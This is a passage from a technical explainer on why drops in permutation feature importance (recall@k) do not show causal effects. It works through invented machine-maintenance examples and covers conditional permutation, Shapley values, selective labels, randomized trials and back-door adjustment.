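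They then added the groups to the shuffle one at a time, starting with those that had looked least important. The gain peaked at 3.899% after 64 groups and then declined. Of the 176 steps that changed AUC, 68 lowered it, so some groups that had looked harmless to shuffle alone mattered once others had been shuffled. Selection may also explain part of the gap between the sum and the joint result, because picking groups with non-negative scores favors those that scored high by chance. Selection on closeup scores can't easily explain the result for clickthroughs, where the individual changes in AUC added up to −10.698% but the joint change was +1.996%.

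The joint result was far more stable than the contributions of individual groups. Averaged over 20 random orders, the total was 3.079%, with a standard error of 0.008%. But of the 176 groups whose individual shuffle had raised AUC, only 53 raised it in all 20 orders. An analyst who plans to remove a set of features should therefore shuffle that exact set instead of adding up the features' individual scores.

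Arun and colleagues distinguish grouped shuffling from conditional permutation. Grouped shuffling keeps the group's own values together but combines them with unrelated values of every other feature, so it can still force the model to extrapolate. An analyst can combine the two methods, which xplainfi supports, by replacing the whole group with values drawn conditional on the remaining features. For two duplicate sensors, this measures what the pair adds to age and running hours.

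The methods differ in what they ask as well as in how they fail:

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | How much does this model rely on the feature as an input? | Rescoring | Extrapolation; substitutes hide each other |
| Shuffle within cells | What does the feature add to the features that define the cells? | Rescoring, plus a choice of cells | Small cells leave values in place; wide cells leave dependence in |
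| Shuffled residuals | What does the feature add to all the others? | One regression per feature | Impossible values; residuals whose spread changes with the other features |
| Residuals on normal scores | The same | One regression per feature, plus the transformation | Dependence that does not fit a Gaussian copula |
| Knockoffs | The same, or which features to select | A model of all the features together | The size of the drop depends on how the analyst builds them |
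| Relative importance | What does the feature add to a chosen set? | Replacement values given that set | Breaks links to features outside the set |
| Refit importance | How much worse is a new model without the feature? | One retraining per feature or group | Random differences between training runs |
| Grouped shuffle | How much does this model rely on the features together? | Rescoring | Extrapolation; no reliable split between members |

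## Model reliance and causal effect

Shuffling, conditional permutation and retraining all work on recorded data and leave the machines unchanged. The maintenance manager who is considering rubber mounts needs to know how reducing the machines' vibration would affect failures. The manager can infer this from the drop in recall@k only under strong assumptions, and may choose the wrong action if those assumptions are false.

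### Two interventions

For one site, let $X_j$ be the column under test, $X_{-j}$ the other columns and $Y$ the record of which machines failed. If $X_j'$ is the shuffled column, the expected drop is

$$\text{drop}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[R\big(f(X_j, X_{-j}),\,Y\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R\big(f(X_j', X_{-j}),\,Y\big)\big].$$

Both terms contain the same $Y$, because a shuffle can't change which machines failed.

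A causal effect compares outcomes under two settings of the feature in the world. Let $Y$ now be 1 if a given machine fails and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

$$\text{effect}_j(x, x') = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = x')].$$

$do(X_j = x)$ means setting the feature to $x$ and letting everything that depends on it change. The model $f$ does not appear in the formula, so the effect of vibration would be the same even if the company had no ranking model.

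### The input column as a cause

The drop is nevertheless a causal effect of a kind. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for a causal reading of Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features by averaging how much the prediction changes as each feature's value becomes available. The calculation needs values for the features that are not yet available. One option is to draw them from their distribution given the available features, and the other is to draw them without regard to those features. Janzing and colleagues defend the second option in three steps:

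1. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever causes what outside the computer.
2. An object's true features are distinct from the values that someone feeds into the program. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can change the inputs and leave the object alone.
3. Setting the inputs in a group $T$ by hand does not affect the remaining inputs, $\bar T$, which keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output $\hat Y$ is therefore

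$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

They give an example with two binary features that always agree and a program that returns the first one. The program never uses the second feature, but when both features are 1, drawing from the conditional distribution gives the second feature a credit of 1/4. Drawing from the unconditional distribution gives it zero.

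The argument concerns predictions, but it also applies to the shuffling test. Shuffling sets the values in an input column at random, and recall@k depends only on the model's scores and a fixed record of failures. The drop in measured recall is therefore the causal effect of shuffling the column. Fisher and colleagues likewise describe model reliance as how an intervention affects the model's performance, and compare it with the usual causal question of how an intervention changes outcomes in nature.

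Two replies dispute whether this is the right effect to measure. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues object that unconditional draws capture only direct effects on the prediction. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and gives no weight to the season. The unconditional method gives the season no credit, although the season affects the temperature. The method Heskes and colleagues propose lets the other features respond to a change in one feature as they would in the world, so the season receives half or all of the credit for its effect through temperature, depending on the version. This requires knowing the causal structure, because the same data could also come from a structure in which changing one feature does not affect the other.

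Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditional and unconditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages. Using the unconditional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more, so it is the better guide for an applicant who wants to satisfy the bank's model. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit among correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

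Neither reply shows that the features a model relies on affect outcomes. Changing an applicant's features lowers the *predicted* risk, but the applicant may still default. Chen and colleagues computed the drug response in their simulation from the recorded genes plus noise, so it had no unrecorded causes. The method of Heskes and colleagues would credit a machine's load for raising predictions through wear, but it would also credit vibration whenever the model uses the vibration reading, even if vibration does no harm.

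### From a fall in recall to a claim about causes

The inference "recall@k fell, so the feature influences failures" depends on four premises:

1. The fall is too large for sampling error to explain.
2. It comes from lost information about failures, and not from extrapolation.
3. The lists and labels represent the machines that the claim is about.
4. The feature carries information about failures because it acts on them, and not because something else affects both.

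Even then, we can conclude only that the feature has some effect. To act on this, a manager also needs to know whether raising the feature's value increases or decreases the number of failures.

Good testing can support the premises about sampling error and extrapolation, but it can't show that the feature affects failures. The next three cases therefore assume a perfect test. In each case, the crew can inspect 500 of a site's 1,000 machines. The model ranks machines by their true failure rate given the features it has and breaks ties at random. All counts are expected values.

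### Vibration as a symptom of wear

As in the earlier example of noisy measurements, wear causes both vibration and failure, and vibration itself does no harm. Here half of the machines are worn:

$$P(\text{strong vibration}) = \begin{cases}0.9 & \text{worn}\\ 0.1 & \text{not worn}\end{cases} \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \begin{cases}0.36 & \text{worn}\\ 0.04 & \text{not worn}\end{cases}$$

| Machines | Number | Failures |
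|---|---|---|
| Worn, strong vibration | 450 | 162 |
| Worn, weak vibration | 50 | 18 |
| Not worn, strong vibration | 50 | 2 |
| Not worn, weak vibration | 450 | 18 |

The company records vibration but not wear. The model ranks the 500 strongly vibrating machines first, and they include 164 of the 200 failures, so recall@500 is 0.82. Shuffling the vibration values makes the top 500 a random half of the site's machines, and recall@500 falls to 0.5. The drop of 0.32 is the model's entire advantage over a random ranking.

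If the company fits mounts that remove all vibration, the worn machines stay worn and 200 machines still fail, so the causal effect of vibration on failure is zero.

### Load that acts through wear

Now suppose that half of the machines carry a heavy load, which wears them out:

$$P(\text{worn}) = \begin{cases}0.8 & \text{heavy load}\\ 0.2 & \text{light load}\end{cases}$$

Failure depends on wear as before, and load has no other route to failure. The company records both load and wear.

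Load adds no information to a model that already uses wear. The model ranks the 500 worn machines first, and 180 of the 200 failures are among them. Shuffling load changes no scores, so recall@k does not drop at any k.

Yet load has a large effect. A heavily loaded machine fails with probability 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.296, and a lightly loaded one with probability 0.104. If the company had run all 1,000 machines on a light load from the start, 104 would have failed instead of 200.

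The drop in recall@k from permuting load depends on which other features the company records. If the company didn't record wear, the best model would rank by load. It would find 148 of the 200 failures, and the drop would be 0.24. The effect of load on failures would be the same whether or not the company recorded wear.

### Repairs that mark troubled machines

In the third case, half of the machines have a manufacturing defect that the company has not recorded. Mechanics have repaired 90% of these troubled machines and 10% of the sound ones. A repair halves a machine's risk of failure:

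| Machines | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled, repaired | 450 | 30% | 135 |
| Troubled, not repaired | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Sound, repaired | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Sound, not repaired | 450 | 4% | 18 |

The model's only input is the repair record. Of the 500 repaired machines, 136 fail, compared with 48 of the 500 others. The model therefore predicts a higher risk for repaired machines and ranks them first. Recall@500 is 136/184, or 0.74, and permuting the repair record lowers it by 0.24.

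This ranking is useful to the crew. Repairs reduce failures, but the model uses them to predict a higher risk of failure. If no machines had been repaired, 320 would have failed, compared with 160 if all had been. A manager who concluded from the ranking that repairs cause failures, and stopped them, would therefore increase the number of failures.

If the data recorded the defect, the benefit of repairs would be visible in the failure rates but not in recall@500. The model would rank all 500 defective machines first, repaired or not, because even a repaired one fails far more often than one without the defect. Shuffling the repair record would not move any machine across position 500, so recall@500 would not drop, even though repairs halve the risk of failure.

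The association and the effect can also cancel each other out. If mechanics had repaired 69% of the troubled machines and 31% of the sound ones, about 21% of the repaired machines and about 21% of the unrepaired ones would fail. The repair record alone would be almost useless for ranking, although repairs would still halve the risk.

### Sign and units

*Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) notes that permutation importance does not show the direction of a feature's effect. A negative drop in recall@k only means that the shuffle improved the ranking. The drops for vibration and repairs are both positive, although increasing either one would not cause more failures.

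Fisher and colleagues show where the sign disappears. They consider a binary treatment $T$, other features $C$, and the outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ that a case would have with and without the treatment. Their result needs two conditions. Cases with the same $C$ must not differ systematically in $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ according to whether they received the treatment, and every kind of case must have some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. Under squared error, the model reliance of the ideal predictor is then

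$$1 + \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid T, C)]}\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}}\Big\{\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T = t]\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(\text{CATE}(C) \mid T = t\big)\Big\}.$$

CATE($C$) is the average treatment effect among cases with the same $C$. Importance depends on the square of this average, so a treatment that prevents failures can have the same importance as one that causes them.

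Suppose a company fits a part to a random half of its machines, and the part lowers the failure rate from 30% to 10%. $\text{Var}(T)$ is 0.25, the average variance of the outcome is 0.15, and the sum is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so the reliance is 1 + 0.25 × 0.08/0.15 = 1.13. The reliance would also be 1.13 for a part that raised the rate from 10% to 30%, and for a part that lowered the rate by 20 points in old machines and raised it by 20 points in an equal number of new ones, although the average effect of that last part is zero.

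The formula also depends on how many cases receive the treatment. If every machine gets the same lubricant, shuffling the lubricant column changes nothing, even if the machines would seize without lubricant.

A drop in recall@k doesn't show the sign of an effect or its size in failures prevented, because recall@k divides the failures found by the total number of failures. If failures in the load example were a tenth as common, a model that ranked by load would still have a recall@500 of 0.74, and permuting load would still lower it by 0.24. But moving every machine to a light load would prevent about 10 failures instead of 96. The manager needs the number of failures prevented to decide whether a change is worth its cost.

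Statisticians have long warned against reading regression coefficients as causal effects. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021), a response to an essay by Breiman, points out that people can easily make the same mistake with many tools for interpreting complex models. A drop in recall@k reveals less than a coefficient, which at least has a sign and a unit.

### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

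Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what it means for a feature to have no importance at all. They separate functional, statistical, predictive and causal irrelevance, and divide the statistical kind in two. The three invented features fall into these classes as follows:

| Kind | The feature is irrelevant if | Vibration, wear unrecorded | Load, wear recorded | Repairs, defect unrecorded |
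|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every $x$ | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Marginal statistical | $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional statistical | $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$ | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Predictive | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Causal | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = x))$ is the same for every $x$ | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |

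In this table, $R^*$ is the lowest expected loss that a class of models can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest it can reach without feature $j$. The function $g$ uses only the other features.

The shuffling test is closest to the functional definition, because a functionally irrelevant feature always has a drop of zero. A functionally relevant feature can also have a drop of zero, as age did at k = 2. Repairs are relevant in all five senses, but the framework only distinguishes zero from non-zero importance. The manager also needs the direction, and could not tell from the framework that the sign for repairs is reversed.

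Raskutti and colleagues illustrate the gap between causal and conditional relevance with a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome:

$$X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad M = X, \qquad Y = M.$$

Setting $X$ to a new value changes $M$ and therefore $Y$, so $X$ is causally relevant. But because $M$ copies $X$ exactly, neither improves the prediction of $Y$ once the other is known, so we can't tell from the data alone which of the two is the mediator. The load example avoids this ambiguity because load doesn't determine wear exactly.

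They also simulated ten kinds of data, each with 18 features, and used the true response function as the model so that errors in training could not affect the results. In one simulation, six features were noisy copies of unrecorded causes, much as vibration reflects wear. All six were causally irrelevant but relevant in every other sense. Another simulation had two causal chains of three features each, in which only the last feature acted directly on the outcome. The earlier features in each chain were causes, like load, but functionally, conditionally and predictively irrelevant. Their permutation importance must be zero because the response function does not use them.

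SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, did assign importance to the earlier features in the chains. It averages a feature's contribution over many sets of other features, including sets without the later features. Here, this happens to assign importance to real causes. But the same averaging would also assign importance to a symptom such as vibration, even when wear is also in the model, so a high SAGE score doesn't show that a feature is a cause either.

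### Why conditional permutation does not close the gap

Conditional permutation tests whether a feature is associated with the outcome given the other features. In the load example, load acts only through wear, so it adds no information once wear is known, and its score is zero by definition. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose as an axiom that a feature should have zero importance if and only if it adds no information to the others. Under that axiom, a cause that acts entirely through other recorded features must score zero.

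If an analyst left wear out of the conditioning set, vibration would look important again. Wear mediates the effect of load on failure, but it confounds the effect of vibration because it causes both vibration and failure. The analyst therefore has to hold wear fixed to study the effect of vibration, but let it change to study the total effect of load. A chart that conditions every feature on all the others can't do both, and the analyst can't tell from the data which role wear plays for each feature.

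Conditional permutation also cannot hold an unrecorded confounder fixed. In the repair example, the data don't include the defect and the repair record is the only feature, so the conditional drop equals the ordinary drop of 0.24. Recording more features would help only to the extent that they carried information about the defect.

Conditioning can also create an association. Suppose vibration has two causes, wear and a soft floor. Half of the 1,000 machines are worn and, independently, half stand on a soft floor. A machine vibrates strongly if either is true. As before, 36% of worn machines and 4% of the others fail, and the floor has no effect on failure. The company records vibration and the type of floor:

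| Machines | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vibration, hard floor | 250 | 36% |
| Strong vibration, soft floor | 500 | 20% |
| Weak vibration, hard floor | 250 | 4% |

On a hard floor, only worn machines vibrate strongly. On a soft floor, every machine vibrates strongly, so the reading doesn't indicate wear. The model therefore ranks strongly vibrating machines on hard floors first. Its top 250 include 90 of the 200 failures, so recall@250 is 0.45. If the analyst shuffles the floor column among machines with the same vibration reading, the top 250 become a random selection of the 750 strongly vibrating machines. Recall falls to 0.32, a conditional drop of 0.13, even though 20% of machines fail on each type of floor and changing the floor would prevent no failures.

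Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when changing a model's input does identify a cause. They set a binary feature to 1 and then to 0 in the model, keep the other inputs as they are, and average the change in the predicted probability. The average is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

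- The data include all the variables in the system.
- No feature is a consequence of the outcome.
- The model gives the true probabilities.
- Every independence in the data reflects the causal structure, with no effects that cancel by chance.

Even then, the result covers only direct causes, so it would not identify load.

The guarantee is weaker when some causes are unrecorded. A feature such as vibration then also has a non-zero average, because it is a proxy for an unrecorded direct cause. Cheng and colleagues consider a proxy an acceptable substitute for the cause when explaining a model, but not when choosing an intervention, because mounts act on the vibration and leave the wear in place. Their theory also covers features such as the soft floor, which affects a proxy but not the outcome. Such a feature has no association with the outcome on its own, so the analyst can rule it out with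 a test of independence. If an important cause is missing and no recorded feature affects it or results from it, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal interpretation.

### Lists that an earlier stage has filtered

Ranking data pose a further problem because the model usually ranks candidates that have already been selected. According to *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Liao and de Rijke, 2025), systems that search millions of documents use a candidate generator to make a shortlist and a ranker to order it. A shuffling test on the ranker therefore covers only the shortlist.

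Suppose the first stage at the site with worn machines selects the 500 that vibrate strongly. Every candidate then has the same vibration reading, so permuting vibration in the second stage doesn't lower recall, although the whole system depends heavily on it. The shortlist also leaves out the 36 failures among the other machines. If the crew inspects all 500 candidates, recall on the shortlist is 1, but the crew finds only 0.82 of all failures.

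Filtering can also create associations. Suppose 30% of hot machines and 10% of cool ones fail, and vibration has no connection with heat or failure. Half of the 1,000 machines are hot, and half of each group vibrate strongly. The first stage passes any machine that is hot or vibrates strongly, which gives a list of 750. The weakly vibrating machines on that list are all hot, so 30% of them fail. Only half of the strongly vibrating ones are hot, so 20% of them fail. A second-stage model without a temperature reading would rank the weakly vibrating machines first. Shuffling vibration would then lower recall@250 on this list from 0.43 to 0.33, although vibration has no association with failure across the site.

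### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Many outcomes enter the records only if someone looks for them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as

$$Y = Z\,Y^*,$$

where $Y^*$ is the true outcome and $Z$ is 1 if an earlier decision allowed anyone to observe it, and 0 otherwise. In medicine, the related problem is verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a definitive examination.

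Suppose 20% of the 1,000 machines have a hidden crack, regardless of vibration. Half of the machines vibrate strongly. In the past, crews opened 90% of those and 10% of the others, and they found every crack in the machines they opened. The records therefore show 90 cracks in strongly vibrating machines and 10 in the rest. If the company counts unopened machines as sound, a model trained on these records ranks the strongly vibrating machines first:

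| Labels used for evaluation | Recall@500, intact data | Recall@500, vibration shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cracks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All cracks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The drop of 0.4 reflects where the crews looked. Vibration neither causes cracks nor helps to find them.

The analyst could correct this error by evaluating the model only on machines that crews opened, because 20% of those have a crack regardless of vibration. In recommendation, *UniRec* (2026) similarly restricts its ranking cut-offs to items that users saw. Such a restriction is safe only if the decision to look depends on recorded features. If a crew also opens quiet machines when it hears grinding, cracks will be more common among the quiet machines it opens than among quiet machines in general. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* covers this case, where the decision-maker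 has information that is missing from the data. Without further assumptions, it can only narrow down the answer, and only for certain losses. An exact answer requires that selection depend only on recorded variables and that every kind of case have a sufficient chance of selection.

The restriction also changes which candidates the result describes. *DUET* (2025) studies the stage of a recommendation system that scores thousands of candidates per request, although users see and give feedback on only a few of them. It uses a second model to generate provisional labels for the unseen items. A drop in recall@k measured against such labels would partly reflect how far the two models agree, rather than how well the feature predicts what users would have done.

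### Inspections that prevent the predicted failures

A deployed ranking can change the outcomes the company later uses to evaluate it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome, they never learn whether the patient would have recovered. Which labels are missing therefore depends on the judgments the model is meant to support.

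At the site where vibration is a symptom of wear, suppose the crew inspects the 500 strongly vibrating machines and prevents a fixed share of their 164 failures. The other 36 failures still happen:

| Failures prevented in inspected machines | Failures left in inspected machines | Recall@500, intact data | Drop for vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 41 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
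| 90% | 16 | 0.31 | −0.19 |

The more failures the crew prevents, the less important vibration appears. When inspections prevent 90% of failures, shuffling vibration seems to improve the ranking. If the company retrained its model on those records without accounting for the inspections, the new model would rank the weakly vibrating machines first. The crew would follow that ranking, and failures would rise from about 52 to 168.

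Once the model is deployed, the vibration reading itself influences failures because it determines which machines the crew inspects. Suppose inspections prevent 75% of failures, so that 77 machines fail when the crew follows the model. If a fault scrambled the live readings, the crew would inspect a random half of the site and 125 machines would fail. An offline shuffle can't show those 48 extra failures because it leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged. Mounts that removed all vibration would cause the same increase, because the machines would still wear out and the crew would lose the reading that guided its inspections.

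## Evidence that can support a causal claim

To find out whether rubber mounts prevent failures, the maintenance manager could fit them to a randomly chosen half of the machines at each site. Nothing about a machine could then influence whether it gets a mount, so a drop in recall@k when the mount column is permuted could be evidence of an effect. Without random assignment, the manager needs assumptions about which variables affect which, and has to estimate the effect separately from the drop.

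### Random assignment

Let $Y^x$ be the outcome that would follow if the company set a feature to $x$. Raskutti and colleagues prove that "no association" and "no causal effect" mean the same thing under three assumptions:

- Randomization: $Y^x$ is independent of $X$, the value that the machine actually received.
- Consistency: if $X = x$, the recorded outcome $Y$ is $Y^x$.
- Positivity: every value of $x$ under consideration can occur.

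The proof is short:

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y^x \mid X = x) = P(Y^x) = P(Y \mid do(X = x)).$$

The first step uses consistency and the second uses randomization. Failure rates therefore differ between machines with and without mounts if and only if the mounts change the failure rate.

This lemma covers one feature and one outcome, but a ranking model also uses other inputs. For one site, let $X$ be the column of mount assignments, $Z$ the other columns, all recorded before the draw, and $Y$ the record of failures. The lemma extends to recall@k in four steps:

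1. The draw makes every arrangement of mounts at the site equally likely, whatever $Z$ is. The distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is therefore the same as its distribution overall, so an ordinary within-site shuffle is also a conditional one.
2. Suppose the arrangement of mounts does not affect failures at any kind of site, so that $P(Y^x \mid Z)$ is the same for every $x$. Applying the lemma to sites with the same $Z$ shows that $Y$ is independent of $X$ given $Z$.
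3. By the earlier argument for conditional permutation, a fixed model's expected drop is then zero.
4. If the expected drop is not zero, the supposition in step 2 is false, and the mounts affect failures at some sites.

The model can be poor, but its training data must not include the machines in the trial. The analyst must also shuffle values in the same way that the company randomly assigns mounts. If the company draws lots among whole sites, the analyst should swap values between whole sites. If older machines have a better chance of getting a mount, the analyst should shuffle separately within each age group.

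The average effect can still be zero, as with the earlier part that helps old machines and harms new ones.

### Estimating the sign and size

Even after a perfect randomized trial, the drop in recall doesn't show whether the mounts help. As in the earlier example, a part that lowers the failure rate from 30% to 10% looks just as important as one that raises it from 10% to 30%. If the company fits either part to a random 500 of 1,000 machines and a model ranks the machines by whether they have it, shuffling that column lowers recall@500 from 0.75 to 0.5 in both cases.

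For the part that helps, the direct estimate is the difference between the failure rates with and without it, −20 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{500}} = 0.024,$$

which gives a 95% interval from −25 to −15 points. This calculation needs no ranking model, and the manager can compare the result with the cost of the part.

Changing the metric doesn't recover the sign. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, extend Fisher and colleagues' result for a binary treatment to treatments with several levels or a continuous dose. They assume squared error, the ideal predictor, and treatment that is as good as random among cases with the same other features. For a treatment with $K$ levels that occur with probabilities $p_x$, permutation importance is then

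$$\sum_{x=1}^{K}\sum_{x^* \ne x} p_x\,p_{x^*}\,\mathbb{E}_{Z \mid X = x}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_x \mid Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*} \mid Z]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $Y_x$ is the outcome under level $x$. The differences are squared, so the sign is lost here too.

In a simulation by Khan and colleagues, a one-unit increase in one feature raised the outcome by 2 in half of the cases and lowered it by 2 in the other half. The average effect was zero, but the feature's true importance was 8. With independent features and enough data, gradient-boosted trees estimated this importance correctly. An additive model, which could not represent the reversal, gave the feature almost no importance.

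### Inputs recorded after the assignment

The argument for the drop fails if the model uses an input that the treatment can change. Return to the site where vibration is only a symptom of wear, and suppose that a random half of the 1,000 machines get mounts that remove all strong vibration. The mounts have no effect on failure. The model uses the mount column and a vibration reading taken after the fitting:

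| Machines | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mount, strong vibration | 250 | 82 | 33% |
| Mount, weak vibration | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| No mount, weak vibration | 250 | 18 | 7% |

Weak vibration suggests little wear on a machine without a mount, but is not evidence either way on a machine with one, so the model uses the mount column to interpret the reading. It ranks the groups in the order shown, and the top 500 machines include 132 of the 200 failures, for a recall@500 of 0.66. If the analyst shuffles mounts among machines with the same reading, recall falls by 0.05 to 0.61, even though the company assigned the mounts by lot and they have no effect on failures.

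If the model had a vibration reading from before the mount was fitted, the mount column would add nothing, and shuffling it would not lower recall@k. Comparing failure rates directly also leads to the correct conclusion that the mount has no effect on failure, because 20% of machines fail with or without one.

Inputs measured later can also hide a real effect. If mounts prevented failures by slowing wear, and the model used a later measurement of wear, shuffling the mount values might not change the ranking, as with load in the earlier example.

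Crews should also choose inspections during the trial without regard to the mounts, so that the trial isolates the mounts' mechanical effect. If crews choose by current vibration, machines with mounts will seem healthy, get fewer inspections and fail more often. The extra failures would be a real effect of fitting mounts under the crew's current routine, but they wouldn't show that damping damages a machine.

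### Causal graphs and adjustment

Companies often have to rely on records of decisions that people made for a reason. In the earlier example, mechanics mostly repaired machines with a manufacturing defect. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of repairs can start by drawing a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here the defect has arrows to both repair and failure, and repair has an arrow to failure.

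The graph shows which variables to hold fixed. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain Pearl's back-door criterion, which sets two conditions for a suitable set of variables:

1. No variable in the set is a consequence of the feature under study.
2. The set blocks every path between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature.

The defect meets both conditions for repair. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes the most familiar case of the rule, which is to condition on any common cause of the feature and the outcome.

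Holding common causes fixed is not always enough to isolate a causal effect. Suppose running speed affects both repairs and failures, so the analyst holds it fixed. Running speed depends on the site manager, who also influences repairs, and on the quality of the wiring, which also influences failures. Among machines with the same speed, the manager and the wiring become associated, which opens a new non-causal path between repairs and failures. The analyst therefore has to hold the manager or the wiring fixed as well. Zhao and Hastie give an abstract graph with this structure.

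If the company records the defect, the adjustment for repairs needs only a two-by-two table of failure rates:

| Machines | Repaired | Not repaired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 135/450 = 30% | 30/50 = 60% | −30 points |
| No defect | 1/50 = 2% | 18/450 = 4% | −2 points |
| All, unadjusted | 136/500 = 27.2% | 48/500 = 9.6% | +17.6 points |

The unadjusted figures mislead because 90% of the repaired machines have the defect, compared with 10% of the others. Adjustment gives both groups the same mix as the whole site, where half of the machines have it:

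$$P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{repair})) = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.16,$$

$$P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{no repair})) = 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.32.$$

Repairs therefore lower the failure rate by 16 points, although repaired machines fail more often. If the company recorded wear, the same method would show that vibration has no effect, because equally worn machines fail at the same rate whether they vibrate strongly or weakly.

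The adjusted estimate is less precise than one from a simple randomized trial of the same size because two of the four cells contain only 50 machines. Its standard error is 3.8 points, compared with about 2.7 for the trial, so the company would need roughly twice as many machines for the same precision. If mechanics had repaired every defective machine, positivity would fail because the records would contain no data on how such machines fare without repair. Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve this problem.

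### Estimating the effect separately from the ranking model

With many variables to adjust for, most cells of such a table would be empty, so analysts use a model to fill them in. *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026) describes a common approach. The analyst fits a model $\hat\mu(a, x)$ that predicts the outcome from the treatment $a$ and the adjustment variables $x$. The model then predicts every case's outcome with and without the treatment, and the analyst averages the differences:

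$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\{\hat\mu(1, X_i) - \hat\mu(0, X_i)\big\}.$$

The ranking model is usually the wrong choice for $\hat\mu$. Its scores only have to put machines in the right order, so the difference between two scores need not equal the difference in failure risk. It also uses every column that improves the ranking, including consequences of the treatment. Finally, different features need different adjustment sets, as vibration and load did in the earlier examples.

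A separate model can still be wrong. *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* warns that a misspecified outcome model can give biased estimates and understate the uncertainty, especially when treated and untreated cases have few characteristics in common. Khan and colleagues found a related problem with permutation importance. When other features almost determined the feature whose effect reverses, boosted trees underestimated its importance even with 50,000 training rows. They describe this as close to a violation of positivity.

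### When a response curve has a causal reading

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as the analyst sets one feature to different values in every row. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is the same as the back-door adjustment. For a model $g$, a feature under study $S$ and all the other features $C$, the curve is

$$\bar g(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_S, X_{iC}).$$

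If a model predicts the true failure rates from repairs and defects, the curve is 0.16 with repair and 0.32 without, the same as the adjusted rates. Unlike a drop in recall@k, the curve has a sign and a unit.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the causal structure to support the back-door condition, and a suitable plot. The second is the most demanding because the plotted curve averages over all the other features, and none of these must be an effect of the feature under study.

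Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, which include crime and distance to the city center. The curves suggest that prices hardly change with pollution until it reaches a certain level, and then fall. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the fall is caused by pollution or by a confounder that the data don't fully capture.

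Distance to the city center can affect other features of an area, such as crime. In the raw data, houses farther out cost more. But when Zhao and Hastie plotted a separate response curve for each area, holding its other features fixed, greater distance lowered the predicted price, mainly very close to the center. They read these curves as the direct effect of distance, and the raw pattern as its total effect, which includes the effect through crime. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that a partial dependence plot gives a direct effect on the model's output. Plotting the total effect also requires a causal model of how the other inputs respond.

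Zhao and Hastie recommend these plots as a source of hypotheses, and say the plots should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Permutation importance for treatment effects

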